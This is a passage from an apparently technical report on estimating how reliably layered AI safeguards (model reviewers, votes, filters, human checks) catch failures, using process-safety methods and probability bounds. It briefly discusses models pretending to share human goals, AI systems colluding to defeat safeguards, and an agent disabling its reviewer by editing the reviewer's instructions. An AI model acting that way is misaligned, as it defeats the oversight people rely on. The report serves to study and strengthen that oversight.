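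All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If those accuracies also held for the written answers, the judge approved at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B (51%) and at least 16 of every 49 from Llama (33%).

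Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They tested models from 2024, but a newer paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were more strongly related among accurate frontier judges than in its main panel of ten, even when the judges came from different providers.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little. The results don't show why. The judges may have learned from similar data, or the human markers may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down. In the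 second case, writing down the conventions would probably help more than changing the judge.

None of this work compares planted faults with the faults a system makes itself. The work makes a large gap between their miss rates plausible, but a company still has to measure the gap in its own system.

### When a layer earns credit

In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

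An analyst can't use the picture to estimate how often that happens. Chemical engineers use a stricter method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which became popular after the Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on it in 2001. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each layer that qualifies for credit. For example, if an operator opens a valve once a week and makes a dangerous mistake 1% of the time, the mistake happens 0.52 times a year. With an alarm and response that fail one time in ten, the accident rate is 0.052 a year, or about once in 19 years.

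After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, set three conditions for a layer to count:

- It is effective. It can detect the hazard, work out what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, sums this up as "detect – think – do".
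- It is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem. In the simplest form of the method, sharing one sensor, valve or operator is enough to lose separate credit.
- It is auditable. The company regularly tests the layer and keeps records to show that it still works as well as it did at first.

The refund reviewer isn't a complete layer under the first condition, because it only detects faults and a clerk has to correct them. The calculations so far have assumed that the clerk always succeeds. If the clerk correctly repairs only 95% of flagged orders, 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24% of faults remain, even if the reviewer detects real faults at the same 80% rate as planted ones. The share of orders left faulty is then 2.1% instead of 1.7%.

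The Buncefield guidance is particularly cautious about crediting people's checks on other people's work. It gives a check credit only if someone can explain why the checker would spot an error that the person doing the job had missed. For example, if a worker opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague which valve to check, the colleague can correctly confirm that the valve is open without noticing that it is the wrong one. A person's checks on their own work normally get no separate credit either, because that person's error rate already accounts for them.

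The same three conditions can be applied to AI safeguards:

| Layer | Effective | Independent | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI filter | Only if it blocks the request; writing a warning to a log is not enough | Not if it reads the same badly extracted text as the model it protects | Run known bad requests through it regularly and after every update |
| Model reviewer | Only if something corrects or stops the orders it flags | Not if it sees stage A's record instead of the message; doubtful if it uses the same model | Check a random sample of approved orders |
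| Human who sees the model's reasoning | Only with enough time and the power to stop the payment | Doubtful, because the reasoning directs the person's attention | Mix in faulty orders with convincing explanations and count the misses |

A clerk who reads the model's reasoning is in much the same position as the colleague at the valve. Suppose a customer returns a red jacket, but the model writes that the customer returned a blue one and is owed £80. The clerk can look up the price of the blue jacket and approve the payment without noticing the mistake. The company could ask the clerk to note the item and amount from the customer's message before seeing the model's explanation. The explanation might still help the clerk find errors in the policy or the arithmetic, so the company should compare how often clerks miss errors with and without it.

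Chambers, who assessed LOPA studies for the British safety regulator, says that the method doesn't suit complex systems because dependent failures violate its assumptions. The regulator refused credit for operators who relied on the same sensor as the control system or had other demands on their time. Many AI layers would fail similar tests. Giving them no credit is safe but ignores real protection. The second clerk in the earlier example stopped 260 faulty orders despite sharing some of the reviewer's blind spots. For AI systems, the three conditions are most useful for finding layers that should get no credit. The analyst can then measure the conditional miss rates of the rest.

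CCPS, which produced the 2001 book, has a longer list of seven attributes that includes access security and management of change. Both matter for AI systems because an agent that can edit its reviewer's instructions can disable the review, and a miss rate measured before a model update may be wrong afterwards.

### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the Swiss cheese model to alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave safely in the first place. They consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

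- cost: developers won't accept the expense or loss of performance
- capability: systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps
- deception: early in training, models start pretending to share human goals
- collusion: AI systems work together to defeat the safeguard
- emergent misalignment: narrow training, for instance on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
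- generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations

The table gives their verdicts on seven techniques. "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
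| AI feedback: a model rates them by written principles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering: developers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
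| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques share five weaknesses, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk. Dangerous generalisation could defeat every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because generalisation is the only weakness in the table that both techniques share.

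The table can't show how often two techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which covers very different cases. Suppose a condition has a 20% chance of arising. If two techniques each fail half the time when it arises and never otherwise, each fails 10% of the time overall, and both fail together 5% of the time. If the condition only raises each technique's failure rate from 9% to 14%, each still fails 10% of the time overall, but they fail together only 1.04% of the time, barely more than the 1% expected under independence. Both pairs would get the same marks in the table. (These figures assume that nothing else links the failures.)

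The choice of conditions also makes overlap more likely, because Dung and Mai deliberately looked at general weaknesses that many techniques might share and left out those specific to one technique. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they describe as promising additional layers because they work so differently.

Some of Dung and Mai's verdicts are also inconsistent. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. That would give it four weaknesses instead of two and undermine the claim that it has among the fewest. They also treat capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark there in the table. In their discussion, they say that representation engineering is prone only to deception, although their table and earlier analysis also list generalisation.

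The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. It gives a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training: all three adjust similar models in similar ways. The evidence is too weak to rank the other techniques or to quantify the risk of any combination.

### A simple check that may be perfect

Multiplying is safe in one special case, even though the two safeguards protect against the same hazard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could credibly claim it was fault-free. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

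Let p be the failure rate of the main system and w the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one request on which it would fail. Both can fail on the same request only if the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and backup is imperfect) = p × w

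The last step is valid because perfection is a property of the backup as a whole. The difficulty of a request can't change whether the backup has a fault. The step isn't valid for two fallible systems, because both failure rates vary with the difficulty of the request.

Suppose the refund company had a simple program that checked every field of a payment order, and there was a 10% chance that the program was imperfect. On average, at most 8.74% × 10% = 0.9% of orders would then go out wrong. There is a 90% chance that the program stops every faulty order, and a 10% chance that it has a fault, in which case up to the full 8.74% of orders could go out wrong. Handling more requests won't average out this uncertainty about the program.

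The reviewer model can't replace this program because testers have seen the model miss faults. It is therefore certainly imperfect, so w is 1 and the limit is 8.74%. A check qualifies only if it is simple enough for people to examine completely and has never been seen to miss a fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of w between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software, so a w of 10% is a modest claim for a few lines of code.

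However, a few lines of code can't determine which jacket a customer meant, though they can block any refund larger than the item's price in the order database. Suppose 2 of the 8.74 percentage points are overpayments of this kind. With the same 10% chance of imperfection, the check reduces those to at most 0.2 points on average and doesn't affect the other 6.74, for a total of about 6.9%. Checking every field would require a reliable record of what the customer wanted, such as a form where the customer selects the item.

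A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification isn't enough if the specification is wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. Similarly, if the company also owed a customer return postage, the refund check could block a correct refund for exceeding the price.

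Every layer that can stop a request adds false alarms of this kind. By Boole's inequality, three layers that each stop 2% of legitimate requests will together stop at most 6%. Making one layer wait for confirmation from another reduces these false alarms but can destroy the layers' independence. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. The plane had a separate low-fuel warning, but another computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed.

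The limit p × w also assumes that the analyst knows both numbers. In practice they are estimates, and one doubt can affect both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has misunderstood its own refund policy:

| | Chance | Stages fail on | Check is imperfect with probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy understood | 90% | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Policy misunderstood | 10% | 33% | 55% | 18.15% |
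| Average | | 8.7% | 10% | 2.1% |

The average of the products is 2.1%, more than twice the 0.9% from multiplying the averages. The two numbers being multiplied are now dependent because the same misunderstanding would make both worse.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability, C, for anything that could defeat both safeguards, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The limit becomes C + p × w, with p and w now estimated assuming no such problem exists. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p is 1 in 1,000 and w is 1 in 100, which gives 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either safeguard can at best halve the total. In the refund example, a 1% chance of a shared problem would raise the limit from 0.9% to 1.9%.

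An analyst who would rather not estimate C can use a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident that p is below 10% and 90% confident that w is below 10%, it can be at least 85% confident that p × w is below 1%. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, even if the doubts are related. If either claim is wrong, the rule places no limit on the failure rate.

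## Bounding the risk when dependence is only partly known

An analyst who knows how often each component fails, but not how often they fail together, can still calculate the system's lowest and highest possible failure rates. This range narrows as testers run more of the components on the same requests. Dependence is also often uncertain in finance, where estimates of how risks depend on one another tend to be inaccurate even when data are available, according to *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025).

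### Separate failure rates only

The earlier examples give both limits for the refund chain. It fails on 9% of requests if no two stages ever fail on the same request, and on 4% if stages B and C fail only where stage A does. The rate can't be lower than 4%, because the chain fails whenever stage A does.

Components that back each other up can't all fail more often than the most reliable one does. For the lower limit, apply Boole's inequality to successes. At least one of n components works with probability at most (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ), so they all fail with probability at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). The full set of limits is:

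max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The idea goes back to George Boole's 1854 book, and mathematicians are still extending it. A problem in software reliability partly inspired *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025).

The bounds for the reviewer are very wide. Suppose the stages spoil 8.74% of orders and the reviewer would miss a planted fault on 20% of requests. The share of orders that go out wrong could then be anywhere from 0 to 8.74%. It is 0 if the reviewer catches every spoiled order, and 8.74% if it misses them all, which is possible because 20% is more than 8.74%. The analyst therefore can't assume from these two rates alone that the reviewer stops any spoiled orders.

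A vote could even fail more often than a single copy. Three copies of stage A make 120 errors between them on 1,000 messages. A 2-of-3 vote fails only when at least two copies are wrong, so 120 errors can spoil at most 60 votes. The vote's failure rate is therefore between 0 and 6%, compared with 4% for a single copy. It reaches 6% if each of the three pairs of copies fails together on its own 20 messages and no copy ever fails alone. That would be an odd pattern for copies of one model, but the separate failure rates don't rule it out. A majority vote of n copies can fail at most 2n/(n + 1) times as often as one copy, which is always less than twice as often.

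For long or unreliable chains, the guaranteed success rate may be zero. Suppose four components each work 75% of the time, so each fails on 250 of 1,000 requests. If those failures never coincide, they cover all 1,000 requests and the chain never succeeds, whereas independence would give a success rate of 32%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the guaranteed rate is zero whenever the average success rate of m components is 1 − 1/m or less. A chain of twenty components therefore needs an average above 95% to guarantee any successes. The three refund stages average 97%, so their guaranteed success rate is 91%.

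Sometimes an analyst can narrow the range without joint tests by splitting the requests into groups. For example, the two readers from earlier, a language model and a set of fixed rules, each fail on 31% of their own hard messages and 1% of the rest. Each fails on 4% of messages overall, so they could fail together on up to 4%. But if no message is hard for both, at least one reader fails on only 1% of the messages in every group, so they fail together on at most 1% of all messages.

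The bounds hold for any dependence, but only if the separate failure rates are correct. If stages B and C fail at rates of 7% and 3.7%, as they did after poor hand-offs, the upper bound rises from 9% to 14.7%.

### What joint tests add

Suppose testers run the three stages on the same requests and find that A and B both fail on 1.5%, A and C on 1%, and B and C on 0.8%. Adding the three separate rates counts a request on which two stages fail twice, so the analyst subtracts the overlaps, which gives 9% − 3.3% = 5.7%. But this leaves out requests on which all three stages fail, because the calculation adds and subtracts them three times each. If t is the rate at which all three fail, the chain's failure rate is 5.7% + t. Since t can't exceed the smallest overlap, 0.8%, the chain fails on between 5.7% and 6.5% of requests.

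The upper limit of 6.5% is the 9% sum minus the two largest overlaps. Li proves a general version for chains of any length. If links between pairs of components connect them all without forming a loop, the chain's failure rate is at most the sum of the separate rates minus the overlaps of the linked pairs. Subtracting the overlap of every pair can make the limit too low. For example, if three components always fail on the same 3% of requests, the rates add up to 9% and so do the three overlaps, which would give a failure rate of zero. Subtracting the overlaps of only two linked pairs gives the correct 3%.

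Joint tests help even more with the vote. Suppose each copy of stage A fails on 4% of messages and each pair fails together on 0.97%, as in the earlier examples. Let t be the share of messages on which all three copies fail. Adding the rates for the three pairs counts these messages three times instead of once, so the vote fails on 3 × 0.97% − 2t of messages, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.97%.

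| What testers have measured | Chain of three stages fails on | Vote among three copies fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Each component alone | 4% to 9% | 0% to 6% |
| Each pair as well | 5.7% to 6.5% | 0.97% to 2.9% |
| All three together as well | 5.7% + t | 2.9% − 2t |

Measuring the pairs is enough to show that the vote beats a single copy, but testers can't determine t from pair data, however much they collect. The chain failure rates in Li's two earlier cases, 73% and 96%, are the lowest and highest possible given the single and pair rates in those cases.

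### Searching every possible joint distribution

With four or more components, an analyst can find the range by linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum when other sums have to meet given conditions. The program has three parts:

- **Variables.** Each combination of component outcomes has an unknown probability.
- **Constraints.** No probability is negative, and together they add up to 1. For each single component, pair or triple that testers measured, the probabilities of the matching combinations add up to the measured rate.
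- **Objective.** The analyst minimises the total probability of the combinations in which the system works. This gives a floor on its reliability, and maximising the same total gives a ceiling.

The structure function determines which combinations belong in the objective, so the method works for chains, votes and mixtures of the two. If the measured rates are exact, the true distribution is among those the program searches, so the system can't be less reliable than the floor. Those measurements can't guarantee a higher floor, because at least one distribution that fits them has exactly that reliability.

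A similar method works for the size of losses. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) divides the possible values of each uncertain quantity into slices and treats the probability of each combination of slices as unknown.

A case with three components is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each component works on 600 of 1,000 requests, and each pair works together on 465. Look at the 600 requests on which component 1 works. Component 2 fails on 135 of these, and so does component 3. In the worst case they fail on different requests, which leaves 600 − 270 = 330 on which all three work. If p is the success rate of each component and q is the rate at which a pair works together, the floor is

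p − 2(p − q) = 2q − p

or zero if that is negative. In the best case, components 2 and 3 fail on the same 135 requests, and all three components work on 465. The success rate of the chain is therefore between 33% and 46.5%. Without the data on pairs, the guaranteed success rate would have been zero.

### Allowing for sampling error

Measured rates are estimates, so Bhardwaj and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval around each one and let the program use any value inside it. They divide a 5% chance of error equally among the measurements. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most 5%, so the floor holds with at least 95% confidence.

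They tried this on 717 missions from a secondary part of their experiment, in which four copies of one model worked on each mission. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the missions.

| Measurements used | Range for all four succeeding, if the measured rates were exact | Floor with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 singles and 6 pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
| 4 triples as well | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

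If the measured rates were exact, the rates for pairs alone would almost determine the answer. Most of the gap between the floor and the observed 53.3% therefore comes from sampling error, because the program uses the most damaging combination of errors across all the measurements.

An extra measurement could lower the floor, because each interval would then get a smaller share of the 5% and have to be wider. Dividing the 5% into fourteen shares from the start prevents this, and here it lowers the floor for singles and pairs only slightly, from 24.55% to 23.57%.

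The program is unnecessary for these 717 missions, though, because all four copies attempted every mission and the analyst can count the missions on which they all succeeded. A Clopper–Pearson bound on that count gives a floor of about 50%, much better than 41%.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Bhardwaj and colleagues sort guarantees into tiers by the evidence behind them:

| Tier | Evidence | What the analyst can claim |
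|---|---|---|
| 0 | The whole system ran on every test mission | A confidence bound on the observed success rate |
| 1 | Components ran together in some combinations | The floor from the linear program |
| 2 | The analyst fitted a statistical model of the dependence | An estimate to report, but no guarantee |

Their software uses tier 1 unless the user states that the whole system ran. It can't check this, because a table of passes and failures from complete runs can look exactly like one assembled from separate tests.

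This default is safe only if the joint results come from components working as they would in service. If the refund company's testers always give stage B clean records, the program will produce a floor for a system without hand-off problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they have an interest in the method, since the lead author is affiliated with the company that develops the software.

Li's experiment on network traffic, which used six language models on two datasets, supports counting failures of the whole system wherever possible. Each of the two stages could leave out the correct label up to 5% of the time, so adding the two rates limited the chain's failure rate to 10%. Counting failures of the whole chain gave an average upper limit of 8.6%. Combining separate estimates for the stages and their overlap gave a limit of 9.9%, hardly better than the sum, because each estimate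 needed its own margin for sampling error.

Even the direct count needs enough data. With test sets of 397 and 109 samples, Li's average upper limit was 12.4%, worse than the plain sum. The 8.6% figure came from larger sets of 3,500 and 1,376 samples. Even then, five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset had limits of about 10% or more.

The linear program is therefore most useful when nobody can run the whole system. For example, a company may buy components from suppliers who provide only pass/fail records for certain combinations, or it may want to know whether a new arrangement of existing components is worth building.

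### Why a fitted model is a poor guarantee

An analyst may prefer to fit a statistical model of the dependence, because it gives one number instead of a range. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, the hidden-score model that Chen used. The analyst adjusts the model until it reproduces the measured rates for single components and for pairs, and then uses it to calculate how often all the components work.

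For the three components solved by hand above, the fitted model has all three working on 392 of 1,000 requests. In the worst case it was 330. Both distributions match every measured single and pair:

| Components that work | Worst case | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 330 | 392 |
| Exactly two | 405 | 219 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 186 |
| None | 265 | 203 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested what this does to a confidence bound. They drew random samples from the worst-case distribution, fitted the Gaussian copula to each and calculated a 95% floor for the success rate. If the method works, the floor should be at or below the true rate in about 95% of samples. As a control, they did the same with samples from the Gaussian distribution, where the fitted model is correct. Each percentage below comes from 200 samples.

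| Requests in each sample | Floor holds, worst-case distribution | Floor holds, Gaussian distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

More data makes the guarantee less reliable because the model overestimates the success rate by about 6 percentage points at every sample size, while the allowance for sampling error shrinks. With 250 requests, that allowance is roughly 5 points, so a sample that happens to give a low estimate can put the floor below the true rate. With 2,000 requests, it is less than 2 points, and the floor is almost always too high. The analyst would see a narrower interval and no sign of the error. The floor from the linear program held in all 1,600 samples, so it is more cautious than its 95% confidence level requires.

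The test shows what can go wrong but not how often, because Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the least favourable distribution that fits the measurements. When the samples came from the Gaussian distribution, as the model assumes, its floor held as often as it should. They had claimed otherwise in an earlier version of the paper and corrected it. But real failures don't always follow the Gaussian pattern, as Chen's results on maths problems showed.

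Fitted models are still useful for checking whether a decision changes when the assumptions do (sensitivity analysis). The refund company could compare three copies of stage A with five under weak, moderate and strong dependence. If five copies aren't worth their cost in any of these cases, the company doesn't need to know which case applies. With four or more components, the analyst can also fit the model to singles and pairs and check its predictions for triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest comparing the fitted estimate with the floor from the linear program, since a large gap means measuring more combinations could help.

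### Checking the results as they arrive

The confidence bounds above assume that the analyst chose the sample size in advance. But a team may watch the success rate and release the system as soon as the rate looks good enough. The rate varies by chance, so frequent checks make it more likely that a bad system will look good enough at some point.

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem with a method based on betting. Suppose the refund company wants evidence that more than 80% of its orders are right. It starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets on each order before seeing the result. After each order it multiplies its money by

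1 + λ(y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a right order and 0 for a wrong one, p₀ is the 80% it wants to beat, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.625, a right order multiplies the money by 1.125 and a wrong one halves it.

If exactly 80% of orders are right, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every order and issue a certificate as soon as it has £20, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. Reaching £20 takes 26 orders if all are right, or roughly 80 on average if 90% are right.

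Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 missions for a system that succeeded exactly 80% of the time. With each of six bet sizes, at most 4.7% of the sequences led to a false certificate.

The method doesn't require the components to fail independently, because it uses only the final result of each mission. But it counts a system as bad only if the chance of success on the next mission, given all the results so far, never exceeds p₀, which is a stricter condition than a low average success rate. Suppose one coin toss decides whether all the missions succeed or all fail. Each mission then has a 50% chance of success, but a company testing against 50% with λ at 1 would reach £25.63 after eight successes, so it would issue a certificate half the time.

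A less extreme version could happen if the refund system works well for a few weeks and then gets worse after a model update. The certificate would be correct for those weeks but would be little evidence about the following month. The certificate also never expires. When Bhardwaj and colleagues fed the software 340 failures in a row after it had issued a certificate, the certificate stayed in force. This is mathematically correct because the evidence had once reached the threshold, but the company needs a separate alarm to detect when the system gets worse.

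### What the bounds cost

The linear program doubles in size with each new component, reaching about 10¹⁵ unknown probabilities at fifty components. Bhardwaj and colleagues solved theirs in milliseconds, but with at most four components, and they consider fifty out of reach. An analyst could divide a long chain into short sections and combine the sections' floors. The result would be valid but looser, and they haven't measured by how much. Li's method of linking pairs is easier to use on a long chain because it needs only n − 1 overlaps for n components.

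Li proves that the number of test requests needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the system's true failure rate and its target, so halving the gap requires about four times as many requests. Suppose the refund company wants to show with 95% confidence that its chain fails on less than 9% of requests. To have a 95% chance of showing this, it needs about 1,200 requests if the true rate is 6.5% and about 8,400 if it is 8%.

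The confidence bounds also treat test missions as independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues found little sign that consecutive missions were linked. As a precaution, they recalculated the floor for the four copies as if the 717 missions contained only as much information as 478 independent ones, which lowered it from 41.2% to 38.5%. The drop could be larger in a system with shared memory.

Finally, a floor applies only to the mix of requests, the model versions and the arrangement of components that testers used. Li tested six models that had each learned to classify network traffic from one dataset, with a guaranteed limit on how often their sets of plausible labels could leave out the right one. When the requests came from the other dataset, the sets left out the right label every time, even for a model whose single best guess was right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty, so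 an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the right answers.

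## Assembling the estimate and checking it against the whole system

The refund company now runs three copies of stage A on every message and takes a majority vote, and it wants to know how many payment orders will still go out with a wrong field.

### The refund estimate

If all failures are independent, the vote fails on 0.47% of messages. Stages B and C fail on 3% and 2%, so the share of faulty orders before review is

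1 − 0.9953 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 5.4%

If the reviewer misses 20% of real faults, as it did with planted ones, 1.1% of orders go out wrong.

A more realistic version changes two of these assumptions. Half of stage A's failures have a cause that all three copies share, which raises the vote's failure rate to 2.1%, and the reviewer misses 70% of the faults that the stages really make. The share of faulty orders is then 1 − 0.9788 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 7.0% before review and 4.9% after it. The rate after review is four and a half times that of the first version, even though the isolated test results are the same in both.

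To find out which assumption matters most, the analyst starts from full independence and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Faulty before review | Faulty after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| The vote counter fails on 1% of messages | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Half of stage A's failures have a shared cause | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Stages B and C fail on 7% and 3.7%, as they did after poor hand-offs | 10.9% | 2.2% |
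| The reviewer misses 70% of real faults | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| All four | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The reviewer matters most because its miss rate applies to faults from all three stages, while a shared cause among the copies affects only stage A. The company should therefore measure the reviewer on real faults before putting much effort into measuring how often the copies fail together.

The 4.9% estimate is probably still too low, because voting changes which faults reach the reviewer. A vote mostly removes random slips, which the reviewer is also good at catching. If the vote removes only slips, a reviewer that misses 20% of slips and 90% of misunderstandings, as in the earlier example, will miss 83% of the remaining faults, and 5.8% of orders will go out wrong. With a single copy of stage A the figure was 6.1%, so the two extra copies would reduce it by only 0.3 percentage points.

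### A real case: reading chemical hazards

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) made this kind of estimate in *More Agents, More Reliable?* for a system that looks up the hazards of chemicals. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard codes. The researchers wanted to know whether to replace the third agent with three different models that vote, keeping each code that at least two of them report. An answer fails unless its codes match the agency's list exactly.

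The models received saved copies of the pages, so the estimate leaves out mistakes by the first two agents. Those mistakes would mislead all three readers.

**The operating mix.** Tunctürk and colleagues divided substances into those with one hazard code and those with several, and assumed that 20% of requests would be for the first kind. They also give a formula for estimating such a share from a log. If m of M logged requests belong to a group, its share lies between

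m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight given to beliefs held before seeing the log. Suppose s is 2 and the refund company finds that 2 of 10 messages lack an order number. The range is 17% to 33%. With 200 of 1,000 messages it shrinks to between 20.0% and 20.2%, which is too narrow to use as a margin of error, because sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points either way. The formula allows only for the choice of prior beliefs.

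The failure rates are also ranges. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior belief about a model's failure rate and updates it with test results. The researchers repeated the calculation with 32 priors and reported the lowest and highest average failure rate. Each prior links the two groups of substances, so failures in one group raise the estimate in the other. No model failed on a substance with a single code, but the upper estimates for that group run from 7.6% to 13.7%.

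These ranges also leave out sampling error. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed on 30 of 70 runs with several codes, and its range for those runs is 42.3% to 43.7%. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be about 31% to 55%.

| | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
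| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Tunctürk and colleagues used a Bayesian network to calculate the vote's failure risk from those of the models. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Here it reduces to the earlier formula for a vote with a fallible counter. They assume that the counter, or voter, fails on 0.1% of requests.

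At the upper ends of their ranges, the three models fail on 2.6%, 12.9% and 43.7% of substances with several codes. If failures are independent, the three pairs fail together on 0.34%, 1.14% and 5.64%. These add up to 7.1%, and subtracting the extra counts of cases where all three fail leaves 6.8%. The voter raises this to 6.9%. The same calculation gives 3.4% for substances with one code. Weighting the two rates by the operating mix gives 0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 6.9% = 6.2%.

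Most of the risk comes from the two weaker models outvoting GPT-5-mini. The calculation slightly overestimates the risk because the system votes on each code separately, so two models that omit different codes don't make the result wrong.

**The common-cause and voter terms.** The common-cause fraction here is a share of the best model's failures, since a cause that defeats all three models can't occur more often than the best one fails. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This small increase understates how much dependence could matter, because the term can't represent a cause that defeats only the two weaker models. At the observed failure rates, those two could fail together on 0 to 10.1% of the runs with several codes, so the vote's overall failure rate could be anything from 0 to 8.1%, a wider range than the published one.

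The voter has a clearer effect. If it fails on 5% of requests, the system's estimated failure rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

For the vote, the calculated range overlaps the measured one. This is reassuring but weak support for the method, because both ranges use the same runs and the comparison doesn't test a prediction on new data. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect both to fail on about three runs, and there were none. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. With seven substances in that group, the chance of no overlap would be 4 in 7 even if the failing substances were picked at random.

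The vote failed only once, and the network didn't include the cause. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree for the vote to succeed, but one of them omitted a code.

The biggest limitation is that the test used only nine substances, which the researchers hadn't chosen at random. They ran each one ten times per model and treated every run as independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the calculated range for the vote widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, and the range for GPT-5-mini to between 0.4% and 33.5%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether voting is better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone, but they do show why an analyst should test what the voter does when an answer is missing.

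### How many runs of the whole system are enough

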